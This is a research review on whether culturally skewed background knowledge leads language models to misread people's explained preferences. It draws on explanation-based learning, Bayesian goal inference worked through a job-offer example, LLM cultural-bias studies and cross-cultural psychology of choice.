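# Cultural and demographic skew in the background knowledge language models use to interpret preferences

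## How a language model fills in what an explanation leaves out

People who explain a preference leave out most of the reasoning behind it, and the listener has to supply the rest. A language model supplies it from background knowledge, the assumptions about people and the world that it picked up in training. Those assumptions seem to be slanted, judging by the opinions models give when they know nothing about who is asking. These opinions resemble those of some populations, mostly Western and English-speaking, more than others. Whether the slant also makes models misread people from elsewhere is a separate question, and it matters most for systems that learn their goals from what people tell them.

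A woman turns down a better-paid job in another city "because family comes first". Most listeners will feel that they understand her, but they have assumed that the job would separate her from her family, that the family would not move with her, and that having her nearby helps them more than the extra money would. These assumptions don't follow from her explanation, since plenty of people take such a job for the same reason and send the money home. The listener also has to decide who counts as "family" and what putting them first requires of her.

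Perhaps she is staying because her parents are getting old, she is the child who will look after them, and she believes a child owes her parents that. Or perhaps she is staying for her partner, who has work here, and her children, who have school here. Both reasons fit her sentence and her decision to stay, but they could lead to different decisions later. Suppose her parents retire to the coast and a job comes up there. She would probably want to hear about it if she is staying out of duty to her parents, but probably not if she is staying for her partner and children. An assistant that screens job offers for her needs to know which reason is hers. In what follows, she is staying out of duty to her parents.

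### Learning from one explained example

AI researchers worked on a much tidier form of this problem in the 1980s, under the name of explanation-based learning. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, gave a general account of it. Most learning programs of the time compared many examples and looked for what they had in common. An explanation-based learner needs only one, because it starts out knowing a lot and uses what it knows to prove why the example is an example. It takes four inputs:

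- The goal concept is the thing to learn, in a definition too abstract to apply directly. In their running example the concept is "safe to stack x on y", and a pair of objects qualifies if y is not fragile or x is lighter than y.
- The training example is a single case: a red box on a blue end table. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1.
- The domain theory is the set of rules and facts that the program may use in its proof. Weight is volume times density. An end table weighs 5, by default.
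- The operationality criterion fixes the terms in which the program must state what it has learned, here easily checked properties such as volume, density and colour. Without it the program could hand back the definition it started with and would have learned nothing.

The program then works in two steps. It explains: the box weighs 0.1, the table weighs 5, so the box is lighter, so the stack is safe. The colours play no part in the proof, and the program drops them. Then it generalizes, by going backwards through the proof and working out what had to be true for each step to go through, with variables in place of this particular box. The result is a rule:

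volume(x) × density(x) < 5, and y is an end table → it is safe to stack x on y

From one box and one table, the program derives a rule that covers every object and every end table. The rule uses a table weight of 5, which is a default in the domain theory rather than a measurement. In a house where end tables weigh 2, the program will wrongly infer that a box of weight 4 is lighter than the table under it, and the proof will look as good as before.

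In general, the method's explanations only spell out knowledge that was already implicitly available, according to *Theory-Based Inductive Learning* (2013). Mitchell and colleagues accept this but point out that doing so can still be very useful. For example, the rules of chess determine the best strategy, but someone who has just read them still has to learn it. However, the learner can conclude only what its domain theory supports. In *The Classification, Detection and Handling of Imperfect Theory Problems*, Rajamoney and DeJong (1987) call such programs "fundamentally limited" by the knowledge initially written into them.

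One early program applied the idea to people. Gerald DeJong gave it a story in which John kidnaps Mary, and Mary's rich father Fred pays $250,000 to get her back. The program derived a general scheme for kidnapping, in which someone who wants money takes a person whom someone rich values. It dropped Mary's blue jeans as irrelevant, like the colour of the box. To explain why Fred paid, the program needed the fact that he valued Mary. In the version that Mitchell and colleagues print, this follows from a rule in the domain theory that a father loves and values his child. The rule is background knowledge about families, written by hand, and it covers only what a father feels for his child. A program with only that rule could not explain why a daughter gives up money for her father, which is close to what the woman with the job offer is doing.

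Mitchell and colleagues expected most real domain theories to be imperfect, and described three kinds of imperfection. An incomplete theory lacks something that the proof needs. No theory of economics can prove why a given stock doubled in a year, although even a weak one suggests that the company's cash is relevant and its president's middle initial is not. An intractable theory contains the answer, but deriving it takes far too long, as it would to justify an opening move in chess from the rules alone. An inconsistent theory supports contradictory conclusions. Their own stacking theory is inconsistent because it gives one weight by calculation for an end table of known volume and density, and can give another by default.

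Rajamoney and DeJong thought these categories were too vague to separate cleanly, and they added two cases that matter more here than the original three. A theory can contain a wrong rule, or it can lack detail, so that the program completes several explanations when only one can be true. In their example of the second case, somebody heats a mixture of alcohol and water in a still, and a liquid collects in a second container. The program's theory doesn't specify which boils first, so the program builds three complete explanations, in which the liquid is alcohol, water, or both. An experiment on the liquid can then show which is right. Someone who hears "family comes first" can likewise form several complete interpretations, and can choose between them by asking the speaker what she means or letting her go on talking.

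### A theory that nobody wrote

A language model's background knowledge is held in billions of numbers rather than in written rules like the one about fathers. Training adjusts these numbers so that they make some words more probable than others after a given text. They now take the place of the domain theory, and some recent systems openly use them for connections that somebody would have had to write down in 1986. In *QuickLAP* (2025), a system that learns preferences from a person's physical corrections and remarks, one language model identifies which features of the task a remark is about and another determines how they should change. *Language and Experience* (2025) uses Llama 3.1 70B to supply the probability that a speaker with certain beliefs about the world would give a certain piece of advice.

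A language model's background knowledge covers far more situations than an explanation-based learner's. Its training text includes eldest sons, adoptive aunts and families that live on remittances, so it rarely gets stuck for lack of a rule. But this also makes gaps in its knowledge harder to detect. Rajamoney and DeJong list the signs that an explanation-based learner has a bad theory: a gap in the proof, a contradiction, several rival proofs, or a program that runs out of time. A language model may show none of these. If asked why the woman refused the job, it will produce a fluent reading (the goal or value it infers from her words) whether or not its background knowledge covers women like her.

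When a language model misinterprets a preference, no one can simply look up the assumption responsible. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend flights. Over several rounds, the model is shown which of three flights a user picks and must infer how much price, duration, stops and departure time matter to that user. The researchers describe the model's beliefs about the user as "not transparent", and they estimated them with probes, which are simple statistical models trained on the network's internal activity. A model without special training recommended flights at close to chance level. A model trained on an ideal reasoner's recommendations agreed with that reasoner 84% of the time, and one trained on users' true choices agreed with it 69% of the time. The model trained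 on users' choices held more information about the user internally than it used in its recommendations. A model's recommendations are therefore an unreliable guide to its assumptions about a person, even in a task with four numerical features, and assumptions about what "family" requires of a grown daughter are much harder to probe for.

A model may not even have a single theory. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models for the probabilities of related events, each in a separate chat. For almost every combination of model and rule tested, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked for the same probabilities within one chat, the violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma 4 31B. Their explanation is that the models can apply the rules well enough but have no persistent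 common representation to draw on across conversations. This is the inconsistent theory again, but harder to catch. The woman could explain herself on two different days, and the model could interpret her using different assumptions each time.

Both the training text and the human raters could skew these assumptions, making them systematically closer to some populations than to others. Common Crawl, whose web archive is a source for training sets such as Google's C4 and Hugging Face's FineWeb, acknowledges that English is overrepresented in its data. Estimates of how much of the web is in English differ. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English on 49.5% of websites in August 2026, while OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* puts it on about 20% of web pages. *DiSCo* (2026) attributes the British and American lean of six models'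 defaults to imbalance in the training data, because all six share that lean. After this first stage, called pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on sample answers and then on raters' choices between answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters can read the same question differently, and according to *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?* (2025), the majority's votes can outweigh a minority's. Researchers disagree about which stage matters most. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies fine-tuning, rather than pretraining alone, as the decisive stage. In the experiments of *Value Drifts* (2025), the sample answers set a model's stances and the raters' choices then hardly changed them. Yet Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*,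 found that differences from pretraining persisted in reward models, which score answers in place of human raters. When they trained reward models on identical preference data, those that started from Meta's Llama still favoured words about individual achievement, and those that started from Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to shrink the gap substantially. Better raters alone, then, may not remove a skew that came from the training text. These findings concern what models favour, which is different from how they interpret a person's preferences.

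### The job example in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows where a skew could do its damage:

P(goal | words) ∝ P(words | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal), the prior, is how likely the model takes each goal to be before it considers the words. P(words | goal), the likelihood, is how probable those words are from a person who has that goal. Multiplying the two for every candidate goal and scaling the results to add up to 100% gives the probability of each goal after the words are considered. Some systems do this almost literally. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes GOOD, an MIT method for inferring a user's goals from conversation, which gets the likelihoods by having a language model play the user under each candidate goal.

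An ordinary chatbot follows the formula only roughly. Filbry and colleagues found that models that answer straight away depart from it after a few pieces of evidence. Models that reason at length first come much closer, and the best of them stayed mostly consistent over ten pieces of evidence in a game of Twenty Questions. These results are reassuring only about the models' arithmetic. In the Twenty Questions test, the researchers calculated the correct answer from the model's own likelihoods, and in their other test, which used invented classes of protein, they supplied the information needed to calculate the likelihoods. Neither test could therefore detect a model that calculates perfectly from mistaken ideas about people.

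In the earlier example of the woman, the model might start with a 10% probability that her goal is duty to her parents and a 90% probability that it is time with her partner and children (these numbers are invented). She says that family comes first. People with either goal are equally likely to say this, so the probabilities don't change. The model will report that she wants time with her partner and children. This will seem to come from her explanation, but it comes from the model's starting estimate, because what she said gave no evidence about which of the two goals she has.

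She then says, "My mother is getting older." Suppose people who act from duty to their parents are four times as likely to say this as people who act for their partner and children. The odds on duty to parents rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. If she makes two more remarks of equal weight (for example, that her brother lives abroad and that her mother won't accept help from strangers), the odds rise to 16:9 and then 64:9. The table shows these changes, along with the results for a model that gives each remark too little weight and a model that counts each remark in the wrong direction.

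| Further remarks | Four times as likely under duty to parents (correct) | Model assumes twice as likely | Model assumes 0.8 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 31% | 18% | 8% |
| 2 | 64% | 31% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 47% | 5% |

With correct likelihoods, the skewed starting estimate fades as she explains more. Even a model that began at 1% would reach 39% after three such remarks, 72% after four and 91% after five, so with a starting estimate ten times lower, she needs about two more remarks. The calculation somewhat overstates how quickly the estimate improves, because it treats each remark as independent evidence. "My mother is getting older" and "she can't manage the stairs any more" overlap, so the second should move the estimate less than the first did. Many people also make fewer than three remarks, and if the assistant acts on her first sentence, its response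 depends almost entirely on the starting estimate.

A wrong likelihood is a different kind of fault, because further explanation can make the model more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose that in most of what the model has read, people who feel bound to look after a parent say so outright, while people who merely mention an ageing mother are worried about losing the grandmother who minds the children. The model will then take "my mother is getting older" as slight evidence for partner and children. If she tries to make herself clear with three more remarks like this, the probability the model gives to duty to parents will fall from 10% to about 5%. An assistant that asks questions only when it is unsure would probably not ask one here, because it is 95% confident in the wrong answer.

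Writing the rule in logarithms shows why the two faults behave so differently. For n remarks of equal weight,

log(odds after n remarks) = log(starting odds) + n × log(likelihood ratio)

where the likelihood ratio is how many times likelier a remark is under duty to parents than under the other goal. The starting estimate enters once and the likelihood ratio enters with every remark. Nor does the ratio have to be exact. A model that uses 2 where the truth is 4 learns slowly, but it gets there. At exactly 1 it learns nothing, and anywhere below 1, more explanation does harm. So what matters most about a model's likelihoods is whether it takes a remark as pointing the right way, and how strongly comes second.

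A goal that the model never considers is worse than either. Its starting estimate is zero, and zero times any likelihood is zero. Suppose she is staying to keep open the shop her grandfather founded, but the model has only the two goals on its list. Their percentages will still add up to 100, and the model will count everything she mentions about the shop as evidence for one goal or the other. In an explanation-based learner, a missing rule would leave a gap in the proof, but these percentages don't show that a goal is missing.

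GOOD, the method in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), also tries to address this problem by letting the list of goals change during the conversation. After each exchange, a language model proposes new goals, ranks the candidates and removes the unlikely ones. In the paper's example, a shopper's goal starts as "buy cake ingredients" and becomes a dairy-free vanilla cake for twelve. This helps when people name what they want. If the woman says that she cannot let the shop close, the model can add that goal to the list. If she only hints at it, the model has to propose the goal from its own background knowledge, which is where the goal was missing. Until the goal is on the list, the system cannot learn it from her explanations, however much she explains.

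After her first sentence, any of these faults can lead the model to the same answer, "partner and children", and nobody could tell from that answer which fault had caused it. The difference appears only as she keeps talking. A survey of a model's default opinions involves no speaker, so it can give some indication of the model's starting estimates but cannot show how the model would interpret a remark about an ageing mother.

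## Four views on whether skewed assumptions distort the reading

Much of the argument over whether skewed defaults cause misreading comes from work on other tasks, such as coding interviews, recommending neighbourhoods or simulating survey participants. This work supports four views. Each combines results that different teams published for different purposes, and hardly anyone defends any of the four in full.

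### The skew carries over

On the simplest view, a model interprets people with the same assumptions that show in its opinions:

1. A model's training text comes disproportionately from some populations.
2. From this text the model learns what people in general are like, as well as which opinions to give.
3. When a speaker leaves something out, the model fills the gap with what it has learned about people in general.
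4. So it goes wrong more often with speakers from populations that wrote little of the text.

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, argue for the claims about training. Asked how an average person would describe themselves, GPT listed personal traits. People in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies tend to do the same, whereas people elsewhere more often mention relatives and social roles. GPT's answer matters more for interpreting preferences than a model's own opinions do, because it is an assumption about other people. A model that makes this assumption might take "family comes first" as one woman's personal priority and miss that she is describing her position as a daughter.

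Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, come closest to holding the whole view. They had models label what Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts said about their hopes for their children, and the errors varied with who was speaking. They suggest that models bring "pre-conceptions" from training to the task, and they cite Atari and colleagues' results as a reason to expect problems with non-Western speakers. The models they tested are now old, but they suspected that later models would have the same problem.

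A more recent result fits their expectation. In *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026), models often mistook indirect requests in Korean for remarks, while cultural misunderstandings seldom caused them to miss requests in English. The researchers trace some of the Korean errors to food culture, collectivist norms and differences between generations. HyperCLOVA, a model specialized in Korean, rarely recovered the intended request. Perhaps more text in a language isn't enough to teach a model these conventions, or perhaps HyperCLOVA is just a weaker model.

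The third step is the doubtful one. A doctor with no religion can understand why a patient refuses treatment on religious grounds, and a model with American opinions could in principle understand what a daughter owes her parents. The skew carries over only if the model treats an unknown speaker as if she came from the populations whose opinions it shares.

There is some evidence that models start from an American default. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four models how acceptable everyday behaviours are, first in each of 90 named societies and then with no society named. For three of the models, the answers with no society named were closest to their answers for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. This wasn't because the models' answers for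 the United States were typical, since they were no closer than average to the answers for other societies. The answers with no society named also matched the models' answers for the United States more closely than they matched Americans' own survey responses, so a model that uses the same default to interpret preferences might misread some Americans too. However, the test included no speaker, and a model could drop its American default as soon as someone speaks to it.

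If the carry-over view is right, reading errors should grow with the speaker's distance from the model's default, and the errors should lean towards that default. Any of the three faults (a skewed starting estimate, a misleading likelihood or a missing goal) could produce this pattern. The Korean errors look like the result of misleading likelihoods, because the models were given the words but treated them as evidence for the wrong thing. This fault is the worrying one because more explanation of the same kind would not help.

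### Questionnaires are too unstable to show it

The carry-over view depends on models keeping the same assumptions from one conversation to the next. If they did, changing only the format of a survey question should not change their answers, but it often does. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that trivial changes in how they presented the options could shift answers by more than countries typically differ from one another. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, report that GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when they asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when they asked for its "view". Khan and colleagues add that closeness to a culture on a few topics is poor evidence of closeness on others. These findings would imply that a survey of a model's values cannot predict what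 the model will assume about a woman's family.

That conclusion goes beyond what either team claims, since neither tested how models interpret people. Both teams are also more cautious than this view. Khan and colleagues write that their work does not show that evaluations of cultural alignment are fundamentally invalid. Röttger and colleagues found some opinions that stayed the same however they prompted, and when they reworded the questions for two models, each stayed in one quarter of the political map. They advise making "local" claims, limited to the setting tested. For explanations, that means testing the reading itself.

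Röttger and colleagues also suggest a possible explanation, in which a model fresh from pretraining can continue a text as any number of characters and fine-tuning narrows it towards one. They suspect that the models they tested were in between, with a settled character on some topics and one drawn from a range on others. They thought that more thorough training might make future models more consistent. But a more consistent model wouldn't necessarily interpret preferences better, because its character could be consistently American.

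One reply to the instability view is that a model's answers can vary widely but still lean in the same direction. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends its use of a political questionnaire by citing David Rozado's finding that models' political leanings keep the same direction across different tests. Where the direction is consistent, surveys still give the carry-over view some support, even if the size of the skew is uncertain. However, a left-wing lean on a political test is very different from an assumption about daughters.

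Even if the instability view is entirely correct, it only removes evidence that models misread people from some populations; it doesn't show that models read them well. Unstable assumptions would also cause errors, which should depend more on how a person words an explanation than on that person's background. A model's survey score for Vietnam, for example, would then be a poor guide to how well it reads Vietnamese speakers.

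How much harm such errors do depends on whether they cancel out. If the model misjudges each remark by an independent random amount but is right on average, then after n remarks the evidence (in logarithms, as before) has grown in proportion to n, while the typical error has grown only in proportion to the square root of n. The model will therefore probably understand a talkative speaker correctly. But perhaps the opening of a conversation determines which character the model adopts. The same error would then affect its reading of every remark, so the errors would not cancel out. The starting estimate and the list of goals could also vary from one conversation to the next.

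### The explanation fills the gap

A more optimistic view starts from the definition of a default:

1. A default is what a model assumes when it knows nothing about the speaker, and someone who explains herself changes that.
2. Models know far more about other cultures than their defaults show.
3. They are good at recognizing the reasons that people state.
4. So once somebody gives her reasons, the model's default should matter little.

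Nobody seems to argue for this view in full, but it can be put together from two projects with more modest conclusions. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that the defaults of five GPT models resembled the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. For most countries, the answers moved closer to the country's values when the researchers told the models to answer as a person from that country, a method they call cultural prompting. They connect this with the idea that language models are compressed versions of human culture. The idea has some merit, because to predict the next line of an eldest son's letter home, a model has to learn something about what eldest sons owe their families, whatever opinions it gives by default.

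The evidence on stated reasons comes from *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?* (Hudde and Taflinger, 2026). Young Americans wrote why they would or wouldn't date a supporter of the other party, and the most advanced models sorted these reasons more accurately than student assistants did. The models had no information about the respondents beyond their answers, most of which were only a sentence or two, about as much as people tend to tell an AI assistant.

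Young Americans are an easy case, though. If a model assumes by default that a speaker is American, its background knowledge was roughly right for these respondents, and the test cannot show whether it understood their words or just happened to share the assumptions behind them. Hudde and Taflinger warn that results may differ for other populations and languages. They also wrote the list of categories and left only the sorting to the models, so this success has no bearing on missing goals.

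There is also evidence against the claim that models have far more knowledge than they show. In Eriksson and colleagues' test, naming the society drew out little of this knowledge. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size, and for many behaviours they only weakly predicted which societies were more accepting. They did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviours such as talking or reading a newspaper. One explanation the researchers offer is that people write more openly about cultural differences over what is vulgar.

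If that is the explanation, it counts especially against the optimistic view. When people explain something, they leave out what everyone around them takes for granted, and for the same reason they are unlikely to have written it down elsewhere. The woman with the job offer doesn't explain that daughters look after their parents, and her neighbours don't post about it either. The models would then know least where a listener has to fill in the most.

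A defender of the view could answer that the models have the knowledge but the researchers failed to draw it out. Eriksson and colleagues allow for this possibility, and prompts in local languages recovered part of the missing variation. But the extra variation matched the real differences better in only two of the four models, and none recovered the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic.

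Of the three faults, the explanation view assumes that the skew is in the starting estimate and that the likelihoods at least move that estimate in the right direction. The woman's further remarks would then outweigh the model's first guess, and she could name any goal missing from its list. The view therefore predicts that accuracy gaps between groups will be widest for one-line explanations and close as people say more. If the gaps stay open or widen, the view is wrong, at least for those speakers.

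### The remedy does more harm than the default

Some researchers think that when a model lacks the background to understand someone, telling it where she comes from makes matters worse. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, give two reasons related to training. Writers seldom state their own race or gender, so text that mentions a group is at least as likely to come from outsiders as from members. Training also rewards the most likely continuation, which favours a group's typical members over its unusual ones. If told that the woman is Korean, a model would draw on a narrow range of what other people say about Korean daughters. Wang and colleagues expect both problems to last as long as developers train models this way.

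A model may also infer a user's group without being told. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, found that indirect hints of a user's race changed which universities and neighbourhoods models recommended and the reasons they gave. Applicants who shared the same worry about costs and differed only in dialect heard more about lenient admissions if they wrote like Hispanic students and more about part-time work if they wrote like Black students. In effect, the models supplied reasons the applicants hadn't given. The models' replies also obscured the influence of race when the researchers asked about it, so a user would have struggled to find out what to correct.

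*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the explanation view. The study simulated users who mentioned hobbies, food, drinks or character traits that people associate with a particular group, then examined what three small open models had inferred about them. For some groups, the models inferred the stereotyped identity even when the user had begun by stating a different one. For example, a model could infer that a user who had said he was a man was a woman because he asked about clothing design. The researchers could largely correct this by pushing the model's internal activity towards the stated identity, but an ordinary user can't do that. "I am a man" is a fact about a person and not a reason for a choice. But if a stereotype can override a plain statement of fact, it might also override a hint about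 an ageing mother.

These studies show that group labels and guesses can do harm, but none of the three teams tests whether they do more harm than the default. Kantharuban and colleagues found that leaving the group out isn't neutral, because users who gave no hint of their race got recommendations much like those for White users. When Wang and colleagues had models judge or rephrase a given text, the answers were no closer to outsiders' impressions of a group than to members' own views. Those tasks are more like reading an explanation than speaking for a group is, so the case against labels may be weaker for reading than for role-play.

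A label can affect all three parts of the calculation. Suppose it raises the starting estimate for duty to parents from 10% to 90%. This is right for the woman with the job offer. But a colleague from the same country might say the same sentence and be staying for her partner and children. Her true goal now starts at 10%, so she has to explain as much as the first woman did without the label. If most women from that country who say "family comes first" do mean their parents, the label reduces misreadings overall, but those that remain fall on the women who mean something else.

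The colleague can still correct a bad starting estimate by explaining herself, but she may not be able to if the label also changes how the model interprets her words. "My children have school here" is good evidence of her actual goal, unless the model applies a stereotype that women from her country say such things to avoid discussing their parents. And if the model represents Korean daughters in only one way, it may not consider keeping a grandfather's shop open as a possible goal for either woman. The stereotype view therefore predicts that a label will help the model interpret typical members of a group but mislead it about the rest, and that the model will discount reasons that clash with the stereotype.

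### Which views can be true together

The carry-over view and the stereotype view are compatible. A model could wrongly assume the woman is American when it knows nothing about her, and stereotype her once it knows where she comes from. Kantharuban and colleagues found something like this combination in the recommendations they studied.

The view that the skew carries over and the view that explanations correct it may both be right if the fault is in the starting estimate. Models would then misread people who say little and understand people who say more. If the likelihoods point the wrong way, so that models take what people say as evidence for the wrong preferences, the two views conflict, because the carry-over view then implies that explaining more makes the reading worse.

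Instability mainly challenges the survey evidence for the carry-over view. If survey answers turn out to be mostly noise, Atari and colleagues' results become much weaker evidence, but Ashwin and colleagues' results do not, because that study measured errors in reading directly. The two views may also be hard to distinguish in practice. If people from different groups word their explanations differently, errors that depend on wording will also differ by group.

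Critics of cultural prompting object to it for nearly opposite reasons. Khan and colleagues got erratic answers and doubt that a prompt can reliably make a model answer like people from a given country, while Wang and colleagues object that the answers are too uniform. Someone who accepts either criticism can still think that explanations work. The explanation view draws on Tao and colleagues for the effect of naming a country and on Hudde and Taflinger for the effect of stating a reason, and it could drop the claim about countries and keep the one about reasons. Its main practical point would then be the same as the stereotype view's, which is to consider what the woman says about herself before anything about her group.

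### The questions that divide them

Five questions would settle most of the disagreement.

1. **Do people from different groups explain their preferences differently?** If everyone gave the same kinds of reasons and left out the same things, one set of likelihoods would serve for all speakers. A skew could then do damage only through the starting estimate or the list of goals, and the explanation view would be much easier to believe.

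2. **Are models' defaults stable?** The carry-over view can survive a good deal of noise as long as the direction holds. If the direction changes with the wording too, surveys of defaults have no use as a warning of misreading.

3. **Do reading errors follow group lines?** Both the carry-over view and the instability view allow for plenty of errors, so a low overall accuracy doesn't favour either. What matters is whether accuracy falls for particular groups when the wording is comparable, and whether the errors lean towards the model's default.

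4. **Does a stated reason override the default?** The explanation view depends on this. The informative cases are those in which the reason points away from what the model would have assumed, since a model that ignores the reason will still be right whenever the two agree.

5. **Does knowing the speaker's group help?** An average can hide the answer here, because a label may help typical members and harm the others. A fair test has to include people who don't fit their group's stereotype, and has to compare the reading they get with a label to the one they get without it.

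## Whether people from different cultures explain their preferences differently

People from different cultures probably do explain their preferences differently on average, at least in the populations that psychologists have compared. Americans tend to explain people's behavior by their traits, whereas Indians and Chinese more often mention circumstances. American students' choices also follow their personal tastes more closely than Indian students' choices do. But most of the variation is within countries, and some of the findings have replicated inconsistently. Even a real difference would mislead a learner only if people from different cultures also mean different things when they give the same reason.

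### Character or circumstances

Macmillan's *Culture*, a textbook chapter, describes how the psychologist Joan Miller asked Hindus in Mysore, in southern India, and Americans to explain everyday actions in 1984. The Americans cited the person's character or attitudes, rather than the situation, in a larger share of their explanations. According to Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*, the gap was wider among adults than among children, which suggests that people learn their community's way of explaining actions as they grow up.

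Morris and Peng (1994), in *Culture and Cause*, argue that people explain behaviour with implicit theories learned from experience and upbringing. These theories are a human version of a learner's background knowledge. In their first study, American and Chinese students differed over the causes of social events but not of physical ones, so the difference doesn't extend to causes in general. In the second, English-language newspapers attributed crimes more to character, while Chinese-language newspapers attributed the same crimes more to the situation. Language models learn from text like this, so a model trained mostly on English has probably been trained on more explanations by character than one trained mostly on Chinese.

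The two kinds of explanation lead to different predictions. Suppose a model is told that the woman turned down the job because her mother is getting older. If it concludes that she is a family-oriented person, it will predict that she will put family first in many decisions, such as whether to work shorter hours. If it takes the reason as a description of her circumstances, it will predict only that she wants to stay nearby for as long as her mother needs her. A good listener would consider both explanations, and according to the review *Culture and Causal Cognition*, East Asians tend to see behaviour as an interaction between the person and the context.

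However, Miller's participants were explaining what other people did, and so were the newspapers. People may account for their own choices differently.

### Liking one pen and taking another

Savani, Markus and Conner (2008), in *Let Your Preference Be Your Guide?*, compared what people like with what they choose. They recruited students in northern California and at prestigious colleges in Mumbai. In one study, 30 students from each place rated pictures of 64 everyday objects, then saw the objects in sets of four and said which they would take. In another, 49 Californians and 60 Mumbai students rated five real pens and then chose one to keep. The table combines the results of these two studies with those of two others, which timed the students and checked how stable their ratings were.

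| Measure | California | Mumbai |
|---|---|---|
| Time to rate an object | 1.65 seconds | 1.75 seconds |
| Gave an object the same rating twice | 63% | 60% |
| Time to choose one of four objects | 3.79 seconds | 4.25 seconds |
| Chose their top-rated object (pictures) | 73% | 63% |
| Chose their top-rated pen (to keep) | 84% | 62% |

The first two differences could easily be due to chance, but the other three are statistically significant. The gap for pictures is 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. The gap for pens is 22 percentage points, but with so few students the true figure could plausibly be from about 6 to 38.

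The Mumbai students clearly had preferences. They formed them about as quickly as the Californians did, and their ratings of the five pens differed more from one another. They also weren't leaving the most expensive-looking pen for someone else out of politeness. Savani and colleagues tested this with another 102 Indian students, and what a student thought a pen was worth didn't predict whether she took it.

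Choosing also seemed to matter less to the Indian students. In another study, the experimenter took back the pen that some students had just picked and gave them a different one. Californians liked these replacements about one standard deviation less than other Californians liked the pens they had chosen themselves. Among students in Mumbai, getting a replacement made no difference to how much they liked the pen.

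It isn't clear what guided the Indian students' choices when liking didn't. Savani and colleagues mention related work in which practicality predicted Indians' choices better than Americans'. They also tried to make the task more social, for example by having a friend watch, but this didn't bring Indians' choices any closer to their ratings. By contrast, *Subtle Social Cues Increase Preference-Choice Consistency among Japanese But Not among Americans* (2017) reports that social cues did narrow the gap between liking and choosing among Japanese participants. So although psychologists often call both India and Japan "collectivist", people in the two countries may have different reasons for not taking the pen they like best.

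*When Norms Loom Larger Than the Self* (2015) found that Americans and Indians both thought most people would disapprove of someone who chose mainly by personal preference. But when the researchers drew attention to norms, only the Indians changed how closely their choices followed their preferences. A model could therefore accurately predict what a community approves of and still misjudge how much that approval affects the speaker's choices.

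All of these choices were between everyday consumer goods, and Savani and colleagues warn against extending their results to careers or marriage. They cite a 1995 survey that asked people whether they would marry someone who met all their requirements but whom they didn't love. About 50% of Indians said yes, compared with 5% of North Americans.

A learner that treats a choice as a sign of what the chooser likes therefore relies on an assumption that fits Californian students better than students in Mumbai. The assumption still has some basis in Mumbai, where most students took their favourite pen.

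### What counts as a choice

People may also disagree about whether they made a choice at all. In his doctoral thesis, *Cultural variation in choice and its consequences* (2010), Krishna Savani reports that Americans recalled making more choices in a day than Indians did. Americans also counted more choices when both groups watched a video of an actor in his apartment. The gap was wider for important decisions, which Americans were especially likely to call choices and Indians especially unlikely. If that is right, an Indian speaker may be least inclined to talk about choosing when the decision is important, such as whether to take a job in another city. Those are also the cases where a learner most needs to understand her.

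Savani and four co-authors published part of this work in 2010. FORRT's *What Counts as a Choice?*, an online record of attempts to repeat it, lists one success, one mixed result and one failure. In the successful attempt, from 2019, Indians again identified fewer choices than Americans, with nearly the same averages as in the original. Two other teams reran the analysis on the original data, and one could reproduce only two of the five results it checked.

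The mixed result comes from *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2018), a large replication project that tested a narrower finding, that Indians are more likely to see an action as a choice when it involves other people. In the original study, Indians called 61% of their personal actions choices, and 71% of their actions involving others. Among 122 participants at Indian universities in the replication, the figure was 63% for both, so the narrower finding may well be wrong. But 63% is clearly below the 74% and 82% in the replication's whole university sample. Although the replication wasn't designed to compare countries this way, its figures fit the broader claim that Indians see fewer of their actions as choices.

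### A duty that sounds like reluctance

Suppose the woman with the job offer had said, "I have to stay. My parents need me, and my brother is abroad." She doesn't say what she wants, so a learner that expects people to choose what they personally want could misread her in two ways.

It could infer that she is reluctant. On this reading, she would rather take the job, and her parents are an obstacle. An assistant might then look up care homes for her parents, and send her jobs in the city again as soon as her brother comes back.

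Or the assistant could decide that her refusal doesn't express a preference, because her circumstances forced her to stay. It would then fall back on its default assumption, perhaps that people want better pay, and keep showing her jobs in the city.

Neither reading allows that she may want to look after her parents. Savani and colleagues quote Miller, who describes this attitude as "a sense of freely acting to meet the perceived requirements of duty". They also describe an experiment in which Miller and Bersoff asked people how responsible they were for helping someone they disliked. Americans felt more responsible for helping people they liked, while Indians felt obliged to help whether or not they liked the person. Someone who feels obliged in this way can do her duty willingly even if she doesn't like it.

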